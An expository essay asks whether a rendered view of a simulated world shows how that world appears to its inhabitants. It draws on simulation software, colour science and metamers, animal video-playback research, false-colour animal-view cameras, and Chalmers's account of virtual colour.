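# Whether a rendered view of a simulated world reveals how that world appears to its inhabitants

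## Simulation, rendering and the inference from picture to experience

A computer simulation stores a description of a world and calculates how that description changes over time. Weather models, video games and the programs engineers use to test robots before building them all do this. Most people encounter a simulation through its pictures, such as a forest on a monitor with a creature moving between the trees. If the creature and its brain were part of the simulation, and if it had experiences, it would be natural to suppose that it sees roughly the forest on the monitor. Philosophers have seldom asked directly whether the monitor gives any reason to think so. Much of the relevant material comes from debates about other questions, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether a computer could be conscious, and some comes from software manuals.

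### State, update rule, rendering and display

The state of a simulation is the full set of stored values that fix how everything in the simulated world is at one moment. JuliaHub's *Getting Started*, a guide to running the physics simulator MuJoCo from the Julia programming language, simulates a jointed human figure. The state is a single column of numbers that gives the positions and velocities of the figure's parts and the condition of its actuators (the motors that work the joints), and it contains no picture. The guide's code lifts the figure two metres off the ground and runs the physics, saving the column just before each step.

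The update rule is the program that computes the next state from the present one. Writing $s_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $F$ for the rule,

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t).$$

Each application of $F$ moves the simulated world forward by a small interval of time, and running the simulation means applying $F$ repeatedly. In a game, $F$ also takes input from the players' keyboards and controllers.

Rendering turns the state into pictures or sounds for people outside the simulation, and the word also refers to the result. A rendered picture is $p_t = R(s_t, c)$, where $c$ stands for choices that need not belong to the simulated world, such as camera position and drawing style. The display is the screen or loudspeaker that turns the resulting numbers into light or sound. The sample code in MuJoCo's documentation separates simulation, rendering and display. It repeats the physics step until a sixtieth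 of a second of simulated time has passed, gives the state to a second routine along with a camera and drawing options, calls a third routine to make the image, and only then puts the image in the window.

$R$ reads the state, but $F$ does not normally read anything that $R$ produces. Take the rendering away and the sequence of states is the same as before. Programmers rely on this all the time. In Fx2D's *Headless Mode*, the manual page of a small physics engine, a sample program advances a scene by 10,000 steps of a millisecond each and prints the position of a ball, without ever creating a window or a renderer. In Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments for training learning agents, the default setting computes no picture. Even a simulation that does draw may skip most of its own history: the default settings in Strands Labs' *Simulation overview* put 1/120 of a second between physics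 steps and 1/30 of a second between pictures, so three states in every four go by undrawn. (The same independence from the screen turns up in arguments about whether simulated minds are conscious, which is a separate matter.)

There are exceptions. In *No GPU Mode(headless mode)*, a forum thread about the driving simulator BeamNG, a user reported that collisions and the road itself went missing when he ran the program with graphics switched off. Apparently the physics depended on work done by the graphics code, and BeamNG's reply treats this as a gap in that mode. The reply also explains that "headless" in BeamNG means that no window opens, though the graphics hardware still renders, and that skipping rendering is a different setting. So if a manual describes a simulator as running headless, the reader can't tell from that word alone whether it produces images.

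The same state can also be drawn in many ways. Algoryx's *3D Viewer and default rendering* describes a viewer with a key that switches the drawing from solid surfaces to wire frames to bare points. Gymnasium can draw an environment in a window, as a grid of red, green and blue values, or as text in a terminal. An older description of MuJoCo presents its renderer as a replaceable part. A simulated leaf might therefore appear as a shaded green surface, a mesh of white lines or a letter, with no change to the leaf. All of these drawings depict the same state, so if one is to count as evidence of what the creature in the forest sees, something else has to distinguish it from the others. Conversely, two different states can give the same picture, because a camera misses whatever is behind the tree.

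### Inhabitants, viewers and users

A viewer is someone outside the simulation who looks at or listens to a rendering. A user is a person with a biological brain who takes part in a virtual world through a headset or screen. An inhabitant is a creature that is part of the simulation, so its brain also consists of values in the state that the update rule advances.

The philosopher David Chalmers draws nearly the same distinction in *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Reality+* (2022). His "biosims" are biological beings connected to a simulation from outside, like Neo in *The Matrix*, whose body lies in a pod while a computer feeds his senses. His "pure sims" are entirely simulated. A simulation can contain both. In the film *Free Guy*, the hero exists only in a video game, while his partner is a player with a life outside it. Both may stand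 in the same simulated street, but only the player sees it on a screen.

For a user of virtual reality, few steps separate the rendering from the experience. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, defines virtual reality as an immersive, interactive, computer-generated environment, and a headset achieves the immersion by putting displays directly in front of the eyes. The user sees the rendering by the light from these displays. Someone who views a copy of the headset's image is looking at much the same thing as the user, and both have human brains.

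An inhabitant's sensory input, $o_t = O(s_t)$, must be part of the state or computed from it. $O$ need not resemble $R$. A programmer may give the creature a simulated camera and use the same graphics code for both, or may give it a short list of distances. According to the manual for Holodeck, a simulator for training agents, turning off the drawing of the main window makes the picture there seem to freeze, while the agent's own cameras and other sensors go on updating. Drawing code produces those camera images too, but they are sensory input, and the person at the frozen window does not see them. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.sapien_env*, from a robot simulator, has one list of the forms in which an agent can receive observations, including "none", and another list of the forms in which the program can draw the scene.

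People who work with simulation software easily confuse the rendered picture with what the agent sees. Gymnasium's documentation describes the rendering command as a way to help visualise what the agent sees, but other commands return the agent's observation, which is separate from the picture. This loose wording does no harm to someone checking whether a robot has fallen over. The program that chooses an agent's actions usually runs alongside the simulated world and not within its state, so most such agents are not inhabitants in the strict sense. The only point that carries over to inhabitants is that the picture made for people can differ from the data the creature receives.

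### Experience, and what "appears" can mean

Phenomenal experience is what it is like for a subject to see, hear or feel something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the example of staring at a turquoise colour patch in a paint shop: there is something it is like to do so, and it differs from what it is like to look at a dull brown patch. Qualia are the felt qualities that make up the difference. The word has a history that still causes trouble. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, philosophers such as C. I. Lewis used it for properties of sense-data, the inner objects that perceivers were once widely thought to be directly aware of, and when sense-data fell out of favour the word survived as a near synonym for the what-it-is-like side of experience. Some writers still reserve it for qualities that are nonphysical, beyond description and impossible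 for their owner to be wrong about. One can deny that there are any of those and still agree that turquoise looks different from brown, and that broad sense is enough for asking about an inhabitant. (Illusionists go further and hold that experience itself only seems to exist.)

The sense-datum theory is also relevant here, though its defenders were not writing about simulations, because it likened having a visual experience to looking at an inner picture. Anyone who half believes this can easily imagine that the inhabitant has a picture in its head and that the monitor shows a copy of it. If the inhabitant has no inner picture, there is less for the monitor to copy.

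The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* distinguishes the quality in a sensory state, such as the colour one experiences, from what it is like for the subject to experience that quality. Many writers conflate the two. A comparison between a viewer and an inhabitant concerns the second, since it compares what it is like for each of them.

The question "How does the leaf appear to the creature?" may be about what information the creature has. If its simulated eye delivers one number, higher for living leaves than for dead ones, the creature has information about which leaves are alive. The question may instead be about what the creature takes the world to be like. If the number leads the creature to treat the leaf as fresh and eat it, then it takes the leaf to be fresh, at least in the limited sense that behaviour can show. Or the question may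 be about what the creature's experience is like, which the first two answers leave open. The computer scientist McDermott notes that he might be able to build a machine that told red things from green ones, but that, at first glance, neither colour would look any particular way to it.

Ordinary speech also mixes these matters in human cases. Brogaard (2014), in *The Phenomenal Use of ‘Look’ and Perceptual Representation*, reviews a classification of "appear" words that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1957. Someone who hears a flood warning on the radio and says it looks as if everyone ought to evacuate is reporting what the evidence supports. If the station then announces that the warning was a hoax, it no longer looks that way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, fins at the ends of two equal lines make one seem longer, and it still seems longer to a person who has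 measured both. Brogaard reports that some philosophers deny that "look" has a special meaning reserved for cases like the illusion. That dispute is about a word, and whichever side is right, a person can believe the lines are equal while having an experience that suggests they are not.

In Chisholm's remaining use, the comparative one, we say that a thing looks the way certain other things look under certain conditions. This use can mislead when applied to an inhabitant. Suppose we learn that the leaf looks to the creature the way grass looks to it. We would have discovered something about how the creature sorts things, but not whether its experience resembles ours. The comparison would be true even if grass looked quite different to the creature than it does to us, as long as the leaf and grass looked alike to the creature.

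### The inference in four steps

A viewer sees a green leaf on the screen and concludes that it looks green, in the way it does to the viewer, to a creature standing in front of it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. The picture shows a feature of the simulated world: the leaf there is green.
2. That feature reaches the creature's senses.
3. The creature has phenomenal experience at all.
4. Its experience of the leaf resembles the experience that the picture causes in the viewer.

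This division into steps is a reconstruction. Chalmers and the other writers above discuss parts of it, mostly for other purposes. The steps are also not fully separate. A creature without experience has nothing that could resemble the viewer's experience, so testing step 4 by itself requires reading it conditionally, as a claim about the experience the creature has or would have. If a step fails, the creature might still see green, but the picture would no longer be a reason to think so.

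Step 1 fails if the simulation's state records the leaf's shape, position and mass but not its colour. The drawing program fills the outline with green because a programmer picked green, so only the picture has a colour. (Chalmers has proposed a sense in which digital objects do have "virtual" colours, which depend on the experiences they cause in users.) The other steps could still hold in some form. If the programmer feeds the same image to the creature's simulated eyes, a conscious creature with vision like ours might see the leaf much as the viewer does. Their experiences would then match because both come from the same drawing program, even though the simulated leaf has no colour.

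Or the state may hold a colour value for the leaf, which the picture reproduces faithfully, while the creature's senses register only distance and touch. Step 2 then fails because no colour signal from the leaf reaches the creature. This is true even if the creature is richly conscious and has a brain that would respond to a green signal with an experience just like the viewer's.

Doubts about step 3 remain even if the stored colour reaches the creature's eyes intact and its brain sorts leaves as well as ours do. The extreme case is the philosophical zombie, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that experiences nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who use the example normally claim only that such a being is imaginable and therefore possible in principle, not that the laws of nature allow one. Some critics accept that it is conceivable but deny that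 it is possible. The doubt about a simulated creature doesn't depend on zombies being possible, because a computer is not a physical duplicate of a brain. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological systems. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, favours functionalism, on which experience depends on a system's pattern of causal relations rather than its material, but he allows that biological views are serious possibilities.

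Step 4 could fail even for a creature that is conscious and gets the leaf's colour through its senses. In the inverted spectrum puzzle, two people agree that tomatoes are red and grass is green, but one has the experience when looking at grass that the other has when looking at tomatoes. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible if the two people's minds work identically. A common reply is that their minds would have to differ in some detail, much as two computers can both multiply correctly while running different programs. Even if that is right, two creatures that differ internally could sort and name colours alike but experience them differently, and an inhabitant's makers may have given it a brain unlike any animal's. Human viewers' experiences vary too. A colour-blind viewer and one with typical vision can have different experiences of the same green leaf on the same screen,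 so there is no single experience for the creature's to resemble until someone specifies a viewer.

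## How a rendering gets its colours and sounds

Graphics software is designed for a viewer with average human colour vision. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published a mathematical description of this vision, called the "standard observer". The data came from experiments in which people adjusted a mixture of red, green and blue light until it matched a light of a single wavelength. Colour standards for screens are still based on those matches, so the matches affect pictures of a simulated world even when none of its inhabitants have human eyes.

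### From a lit surface to a screen colour

Suppose a lamp lights a patch of leaf. Let $E(\lambda)$ be the strength of the lamp's light at wavelength $\lambda$, and let $\rho(\lambda)$ be the fraction of that light that the leaf reflects. If we ignore gloss and viewing angle, the light travelling from the leaf to the eye is $E(\lambda)\rho(\lambda)$.

The standard observer consists of three curves, the colour-matching functions $\bar{x}$, $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{z}$, which give each wavelength three weights. The renderer multiplies the reflected light by each curve in turn and adds up the results in small steps of wavelength:

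$$X = k\sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)\,\bar{x}(\lambda)\,\Delta\lambda$$

$Y$ and $Z$ come from the same sum, with $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{z}$ in place of $\bar{x}$. The constant $k = 1/\sum E(\lambda)\bar{y}(\lambda)\Delta\lambda$ sets $Y$ to 1 for a surface that reflects all the light falling on it, however strong the lamp is. According to *SpectralNeRF* (2023), which presents a rendering method based on neural networks, the curves run from 380 to 780 nanometres and describe the average colour perception of a sample of people. Light outside that range has no effect on the sums, so $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ would be the same whether a leaf reflected all the ultraviolet that falls on it or none.

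A screen needs amounts of red, green and blue, so the renderer multiplies $(X, Y, Z)$ by a 3 × 3 matrix to get them. For sRGB, the usual standard for monitors, the red amount is about $3.24X - 1.54Y - 0.50Z$. *SpectralGaussians* (2024), which describes another rendering method, lists two further steps: gamma correction, which adjusts brightness values nonlinearly, and clipping, which forces every value into the range from 0 to 1. Some lights, such as a blue-green of a single wavelength, call for a negative amount of red, which no screen can emit, so clipping sets the red to 0. Two lights that a person could easily tell apart may therefore become the same colour on the screen.

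Rendering colours for an average person still requires choosing a definition of average colour vision. The CIE added a second standard observer in 1964, based on larger patches of colour, and *Adversarial Networks for Spatial Context-Aware Spectral Image Reconstruction from RGB* (2017) used it to turn spectral photographs into ordinary pictures. The paper points out that a spectrum determines its RGB values only after someone has chosen the observer and the output colour space.

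Most renderers never compute the sum over wavelengths. Yu, Guarnera and Guarnera (2026) report in *Spectral Rendering Without a Spectral Renderer* that commercial game engines, the modelling program Blender and most other rendering software accept and produce only RGB values. The program multiplies the leaf's red, green and blue values by the lamp's. This is quick, but the result can differ from that of a full calculation, especially under lamps with uneven spectra. Yu and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable, because a code with fewer numbers than there are wavelength bands can't preserve both the addition and the multiplication of every possible spectrum and still keep different spectra distinct. For the spectra that materials and lamps usually have, they get close to the full calculation with six numbers, which an unmodified RGB renderer can process in two passes.

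Some renderers follow individual wavelengths, and the standard observer affects these too. *The Iray Light Transport Simulation and Rendering System* (2017) describes a renderer that can simulate up to three wavelengths at once and typically picks them according to the colour-matching functions, so most of its computation goes to the light that matters most to human vision. To make a picture for a creature with ultraviolet vision, someone would have to change how the renderer calculates the light as well as how it converts the result to RGB.

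### Three numbers and metamers

A spectrum measured every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780 consists of 81 numbers. Three numbers can replace them without a noticeable difference because most people see colour with three kinds of cone cell in the retina. Each kind responds to a broad range of wavelengths, some more strongly than others, and its response depends only on their combined effect. A little light at a wavelength the cone is sensitive to can therefore produce the same response as a lot of light at one it barely responds to.

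$X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are, to a good approximation, weighted sums of the three cone totals. If two lights have the same $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, they have the same effect on the standard observer's cones, and no later stage of vision can recover the difference between them. Lights or surfaces that differ physically but match for a given eye are called metamers for that eye. The eye can be represented as a matrix $A$ with three rows, and two different spectra $s_1$ and $s_2$ are metamers when $A(s_1 - s_2) = 0$. With 81 bands, the differences that the eye misses form a space of at least 78 dimensions.

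Screens depend on metamers, which are lights that differ physically but look the same. A monitor shows a leaf by mixing three lights, and the mixture differs from the light a real leaf reflects. Fleishman and Endler (2000) explain in *Some comments on visual perception and the use of video playback* that the mixture stimulates the human receptors in approximately the same relative proportions as the leaf would. They were writing for biologists who show videos to animals, and their point was that the proportions are right only for humans.

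Even among humans the match has limits. People with only two working kinds of cone can't distinguish some lights that others can, and people with typical vision differ slightly in the sensitivity of their cones. Surroundings also affect how a colour looks, so the same grey square looks lighter on black than on white.

A further limit matters more for the question about inhabitants. In the experiments behind the standard observer, people reported only when two lights looked the same. They could not have reported what either light looked like to them in a form that fits into the curves. Two people whose spectra were inverted relative to each other, as in the puzzle about tomatoes and grass, would contribute identical data if they accepted the same matches. So we can use the numbers in a rendered picture to predict which patches a human viewer will find alike, but not how those patches will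 look to that viewer.

### A leaf, a flower and a berry

An invented example shows what can happen when a creature's eyes differ from ours. Suppose that simulated surfaces reflect light in only four bands, $b_1$ to $b_4$, and that the light falling on them is equally strong in all four. We can think of $b_1$ as ultraviolet. The renderer sets $R = b_4$, $G = b_3$ and $B = b_2$, and ignores $b_1$. The creature has two receptors, with responses $U = b_1$ and $V = (b_2 + b_3 + b_4)/3$.

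| Surface | Reflectance ($b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4$) | Screen ($R, G, B$) | Creature ($U, V$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Flower | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Berry | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |

The leaf and the flower are the same green on the screen, and the berry is red. The creature can't tell the leaf and the berry apart by colour, which makes them metamers for it, but it can distinguish the flower from both because the flower's $U$ is nine times as high.

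The renderer applies its rule correctly to every surface, and the difference between leaf and berry on the screen corresponds to a real difference in the simulated reflectances. But the creature's receptors don't distinguish leaf from berry, though they do distinguish leaf from flower, a difference the picture omits. A viewer who watched the creature walk past red berries and head straight for a flower among green leaves might well conclude that it was following a scent.

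Matches also depend on the light. If the simulated sun emits nothing in $b_4$, the creature's $V$ falls to about 0.27 for the leaf and to 0.1 for the berry, so the creature can now tell them apart. The leaf and the flower still match on the screen, as they would under any light, because they differ only in a band the renderer never uses.

A renderer with $B = b_1$ instead of $B = b_2$ would do better, because all three surfaces would have different colours on the screen. But the leaf and the berry would still look different from each other, and under even light they don't differ for the creature. To draw exactly the distinctions that the creature's receptors make, a programmer would first need to know what the receptors are, and then build the picture from $U$ and $V$.

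### Light, labels and palettes

All this assumed that the simulated surfaces reflect light. Whether they do depends on what the state contains and how the update rule uses it, and both vary widely between simulations.

In the most complete case, the simulated world includes light. The state records how much light of each wavelength is travelling where, and the update rule moves it, so that a leaf absorbs some and reflects the rest. A simulated eye could then respond to this light even if no one outside the simulation rendered an image.

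A simulated forest can look sunlit on a monitor even if the simulated world contains no light, because in many programs light exists only in the rendering. A typical method traces possible light paths backwards from the camera into the scene and ignores light that would never reach the camera. When rendering is off, the program computes no light.

More often the state, or a file attached to it, holds a colour label, usually three RGB values that an artist chose because they looked right on a screen. If an artist had painted the leaf and the flower by eye, both would carry the label (0.1, 0.6, 0.2), and the difference in $b_1$ would not exist anywhere. The creature's $U$ receptor would have nothing to respond to until somebody made up a value. Renderers that need spectra make up these values, as Iray does when it converts colour input into spectra while it runs. Yu and colleagues review several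 conversion methods and note that a spectrum reconstructed from three numbers is one of many possible metamers, and that the choice of method determines which one. The choice hardly matters for a human viewer under ordinary light. It could matter a lot for the creature, which these methods were never meant for, because one method might give the flower a $b_1$ of 0.1 and another a $b_1$ of 0.9 while the picture on the screen stayed the same.

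A label may be even cruder, such as the word "green" or an entry number in a table of colours. Older video games often drew two kinds of enemy from the same set of shapes by switching to a different colour table.

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, with no light or labels. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three becomes alive, and every other cell is dead. Programs commonly draw live cells black on white, but yellow on grey would work equally well. Some programs colour a cell by how long it has been alive. If old cells are blue, the picture correctly shows which cells are old, but the programmer chose the colour.

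Even if the palette is arbitrary, a viewer can read the whole state from the picture as long as live and dead cells always get different colours. The first step of the inference, from the picture to a feature of the simulated world, therefore works for the pattern of differences but not for a specific colour such as yellow. When the colour comes from a label, this step works for whatever the label records, which is usually a colour that an artist intended for human eyes.

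### Animals in front of human screens

The creature with two receptors has real counterparts in the animals used in video playback, a method biologists have used since the late 1960s to study how animals communicate by showing them films and videos of other animals. Fleishman, McClintock and colleagues (1998) warned in *Colour perception and the use of video playback experiments in animal behaviour* that video relies on features of human vision to make the image match nature, and that the match will generally fail for other species.

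Fleishman and Endler took six measured spectra, five from the feathers and eyes of bowerbirds and one from white paint, and calculated how strongly each would stimulate every kind of cone in humans, starlings and guppies. Then they repeated the calculation for the same colours as a computer monitor would show them. The two sets of results were close for humans but often far apart for starlings and guppies.

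The monitor's red, green and blue lights suit the human eye because each can stimulate one kind of cone with little effect on the others. They also suit three of the starling's four kinds of cone fairly well, but the monitor gives off no ultraviolet for the fourth. The match is worse for guppies, because the red and green lights both act on the long-wavelength cone and the blue light acts mostly on the middle one. White paint reflects little ultraviolet, so it is probably tinted for a starling and far from white for a guppy, and a black-and-white monitor has the same problem. Colour reproduction did work reasonably well for an orange-red feather.

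Researchers can try to recalculate the screen's intensities for the animal's cones. Fleishman and Endler found that for some colours this requires more light than a monitor can produce, or a negative amount. *Adding colour-realistic video images to audio playbacks increases stimulus engagement* reports such a correction for zebra finches, based on measurements of the birds' plumage, their receptors and the screens. The researchers had to leave out ultraviolet because no monitor available to them could show it. *An arbitrary-spectrum spatial visual stimulator for vision research* describes a device that lets experimenters choose light sources to suit the species. *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals* explains how to calculate stimuli for any animal whose receptor sensitivities are known.

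The comparison of starlings and guppies relies on models of their cones rather than tests on the animals, so it is only indirect evidence of what they see. *Through an animal's eye*, a review of how animals' senses can upset experiments, notes that nobody has tested how a monitor's primary colours appear to species with different visual systems. It adds that a standard monitor, which refreshes its picture 60 times a second, seems to flash to some animals. Honeybees, for example, can detect flicker at up to about 200 times a second.

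Animals respond to videos, so some of the information gets through. In *When Less Is Best*, female cowbirds told more intense male displays from less intense ones by the picture alone, although the researchers say they don't know exactly what the females saw. The lack of ultraviolet in the video probably did little harm, because there is no evidence that male cowbirds' plumage reflects it especially strongly. A workshop in Lisbon concluded in *Considerations on the use of videoplaybacks as visual stimuli* that video is probably suitable for studying motion, shape, texture, size and brightness, but that colour is difficult.

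This research did not concern simulated worlds, and a starling looks at the monitor, whereas an inhabitant of a simulation never does. A narrower point about colour still applies. A picture that matches a scene for human eyes leaves out whatever human cones can't distinguish, which may be the important part for another eye. If the match fails for starlings, whose cones are not very different from ours, there is no reason to expect it to hold for a simulated creature whose receptors a programmer invented.

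### A camera for animal colours

One way to show people what other eyes can detect but screens lose is to record it and then recode it for human vision. *Recording animal-view videos of the natural world using a novel camera system* (Vasas, Lowell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for moving scenes. Earlier methods took a series of photographs through different filters, so the scene had to stay still between photographs.

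The device holds two ordinary Sony cameras behind one lens, one of them modified to record ultraviolet. A sheet of glass reflects light below 425 nanometres to the modified camera and lets visible light through to the other. Together they record ultraviolet, blue, green and red channels at once. Software lines up the two recordings and uses grey patches of known reflectance to undo the adjustments that cameras make for human viewers.

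The software must then estimate how an animal's receptors would have responded. For a receptor $j$ with sensitivity $S_j$, the researchers define the "quantum catch", roughly the light that the receptor captures, as

$$AC_j = \int_{300}^{700} \rho(\lambda)\,S_j(\lambda)\,E(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

This has the same form as the sum for $X$ earlier, with the animal's receptor in place of the standard observer's curve. The cameras don't record whole spectra, so the software can't compute the integral directly. Instead it multiplies the four camera values by a matrix that the researchers fitted to 2,244 flower spectra and checked on another 250. This works because natural materials have a limited variety of spectra. By default the calculation also assumes that the light is even across the wavelength range and that the animal compensates perfectly for changes in lighting.

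To test the system, the researchers compared its estimates for honeybees and for an average ultraviolet-sensitive bird with values calculated from spectrometer readings. They used $R^2$, which is 1 when the two sets of values, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a straight line.

| Test | Range of $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Videos of colour standards in direct sunlight | 0.981–0.992 |
| Videos of colour standards in shade | 0.928–0.965 |
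| Photographs of colour standards under a laboratory lamp | 0.928–0.966 |
| Photographs of flowers, leaves, eggs and feathers in sunlight | 0.826–0.940 |

Vasas and colleagues attribute the weaker fit for natural objects to shape, texture and fine patterning, which alter the colour a viewer receives. They warn against relying on $R^2$, which would still be perfect if the camera doubled every value, so they also report the sizes of the errors. For colour standards in direct sunlight, the error averaged about 0.8 of a just noticeable difference (the smallest difference the animal should be able to detect), with a maximum of 2.02 for the bee and 1.79 for the bird. Accuracy drops for receptors most sensitive near 390 nanometres, where the cameras have a gap, and estimates become unreliable for those that peak below 343 nanometres.

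The results are good, but they show only that two estimates of receptor responses agree, one from a camera and one from a spectrometer. No experiment in the paper measured what an animal saw. Press reports overstated the results. Smithsonian magazine's *See the World Through the Eyes of Animals* described them as predicting the colours animals see with 92 per cent accuracy, a figure that apparently derives from the $R^2$ values.

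The videos are in false colour: colours visible to us stand for receptor responses that we don't have. For honeybees, Vasas and colleagues show the ultraviolet response as blue, the blue response as green and the green response as red. A black-eyed Susan, which looks yellow all over to people, then has magenta outer petals around a red centre, because only the outer part reflects ultraviolet. White sunscreen comes out yellow because the bee's eye receives little ultraviolet from it and plenty of blue and green. That yellow comes from the colour scheme, although Smithsonian magazine wrote that the sunscreen stands out to the insects as a vibrant yellow.

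The camera's developers are mostly careful not to claim that its images show how colours appear to animals. In *Animals see the world in different colors than humans* (2024), Vasas and Hanley write that we cannot possibly imagine how ultraviolet appears to the animals that perceive it, though we can visualise it in false colour. In Nautilus' *Seeing Through Animal Eyes* (2024), Hanley calls the images "just an abstraction" and explains that they show the estimated outputs of the photoreceptors, not what the animal's brain does with those outputs. He makes the same point in Pioneer Works' *How Animals See*. Jan Hemmi, an expert on animal vision, told Smithsonian magazine that we still watch the videos through human eyes and that there is no real solution to this. He thinks the videos do a good job of showing which parts of a scene appear different to the animals, which is a more modest claim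 than that they show how those parts appear.

The need to choose a colour scheme is especially clear with birds, because they have four kinds of colour receptor and a screen has three channels. In some videos, Vasas and colleagues overlay the ultraviolet on the normal picture in magenta. In others, they choose colours using a model of how much the bird's receptor responses differ. They show one peacock feather both ways. *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* describes a third scheme, with one colour picture for three of the receptors and a separate grey one for the fourth. For predators with only two kinds of colour receptor, the same study reduced the contrast so that human viewers would not see differences more sharply than the predator could.

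The same technique works for the invented creature. Mice have two colour receptors, and Vasas and colleagues draw a mouse's ultraviolet response as blue, its green response as green, and the average of the two as red. If the creature's $U$ and $V$ replace the mouse's ultraviolet and green responses, the leaf and the berry both become (0.2, 0.3, 0.1), a dull green, and the flower becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.9), a violet. The picture correctly shows which objects match for the creature and which differ. Swapping the red and blue channels turns the flower pink without changing which objects match, and nothing about the creature makes violet more accurate than pink.

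### Sound

Renderings get their sounds in roughly the same ways as their colours. The closest counterpart to simulated light is simulated air pressure. If the update rule moves pressure waves through simulated air, a program can read the pressure at one point 44,100 times a second, the rate used for compact discs, and a loudspeaker can play the result. In one respect this is more faithful than a colour screen, because the loudspeaker is designed to recreate the wave itself, while the screen replaces the leaf's light with a mixture of three other lights.

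Human hearing also sets the limits of most digital audio. A recording with 44,100 samples per second can't hold frequencies above 22,050 hertz, which is slightly more than people can hear, so a simulated bat that calls at 50,000 hertz would be silent in it. Formats such as MP3 also discard parts of a sound that louder parts hide from human listeners. The original and compressed versions are somewhat like metamers, in that the waves differ but most people can't hear the difference, though an inhabitant with different ears might.

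Most games use recordings for their sounds. When a simulated boot lands in snow, the simulation's state registers the contact and the audio code plays a stored file, more quietly if the camera is far away. The game doesn't simulate a sound wave travelling through the air. The recording may not be of snow, since sound-effects artists have long squeezed bags of cornflour to make that crunch. A listener can learn from it that a foot came down, and perhaps on what surface. The recording may be neither right nor wrong about how the step sounds in the simulated world, because there may be no fact about that. A simulated creature standing nearby might receive a single number for the step's loudness, or nothing.

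Sonification, the counterpart of false colour, turns data into sound that people can hear. The data may have nothing to do with sound. For example, a programmer could play a note for each live cell in the Game of Life, but would have to choose the notes. The data may also be a real or simulated sound outside the range of human hearing. Playing the bat's call ten times slower makes it audible by lowering it from 50,000 to 5,000 hertz, but also stretches a 5-millisecond call to 50 milliseconds. Software can instead lower the pitch and keep the length, but the call then has 25 vibrations instead of 250. A listener who wanted to hear both the original rhythm of the calls and the detail within each one would therefore need two versions.

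## Whether simulated objects have colours of their own

A photograph can show a leaf in the wrong colour, and we can check by holding it up against the leaf. We can't check a rendering of a simulated leaf this way, because the simulated leaf exists as electrical charges in a computer's memory, and those charges aren't green. Unless the simulated leaf has a colour in some less obvious sense, the rendered colour can't be right or wrong, and we can't infer from it how the leaf looks to the simulation's inhabitants.

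### Red and virtually red

Chalmers's main claim in *The Virtual and the Real* (2018) is that the things in virtual worlds are real digital objects. Roughly, a virtual flower is a data structure, which *Constitution of Virtual Objects* describes as an organised set of bits, such as a list or a table, with a physical machine underneath it.

One of Chalmers's arguments for this concerns perception. When several people in headsets look at the same virtual flower, each has a different image on a different screen, so the flower can't be any of the images. A data structure causes all of them, and Chalmers concludes that the people see this data structure. He compares it to seeing Winston Churchill in a photograph. If he is right, someone who watches the simulated forest on a monitor sees the digital leaf. It doesn't follow that they see its colour, since a black-and-white photograph shows us Churchill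 but not the colour of his tie.

Colour is a problem for the claim that a virtual flower is a data structure. The flower seems to be red, but the data structure is not. If they were the same thing, they would have the same properties. So it seems that either the flower isn't real, or it is real but not red, and its redness is a fiction in both cases.

Chalmers replies that the flower isn't red in the ordinary sense either. He starts from a common theory on which a rose is red because it causes reddish experiences in human observers under normal conditions. A data structure doesn't do this, because the normal way to look at one would be to stare at a circuit board, where it is invisible. But it does cause reddish experiences in people who wear a suitable headset. Headsets are not (yet) a normal condition for human sight, though they are for virtual reality. Hence his definition: an object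 is virtually red if it causes reddish experiences in the conditions that are normal for virtual reality. The flower and the data structure are both virtually red and neither is red, so the objection no longer has a difference to point to. (Alyssa Ney challenges this whole way of defining properties in *On Phenomenal Functionalism about the Properties of Virtual and Non-virtual Objects* (2019), a dispute that mostly concerns shape and space.)

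In the simplest case, a number stored in one entry of the data structure causes the reddish experiences, and any value within a certain range will do so. Chalmers leaves open whether virtual redness is the power to cause the experiences or the stored property that causes them. He also allows virtual worlds to include games on ordinary screens, so the definition extends naturally to a viewer at a monitor.

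If simulated objects have virtual colours, a rendering can show those colours incorrectly. Chalmers imagines someone tampering with his headset so that a treasure looks close when, on the server, it is far away. Someone could tamper with the colours in the same way. But the normal software can't be wrong about virtual colours in general, because its output under normal conditions determines what they are. If the usual program draws leaves green, then leaves are virtually green. This saves the first step of the inference almost by definition, without using any facts about the simulation's inhabitants.

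### One data structure, several colours

In many virtual worlds, a central server holds the shared data and a client program on each user's computer draws the scene. Peter Ludlow, a philosopher who commented on the lectures, pointed out that different clients can draw the same data structure in different colours. It is then unclear which client shows the object's virtual colour.

In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers (2019) responded to Ludlow and the other commentators by saying more about what digital objects and data structures are. The lectures already include a reply to the problem about colour, in a note about headsets. If most headsets make a data structure look red and a few black-and-white ones make it look grey, Chalmers would say that it is virtually red, just as apples are red although some colour-blind people see them as grey. If two very different headsets are both common,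 and the object looks red through one and green through the other, its colour depends on which headset is normal for us. If both are equally normal, there is no absolute fact about its colour, and the object is red relative to one headset and green relative to the other.

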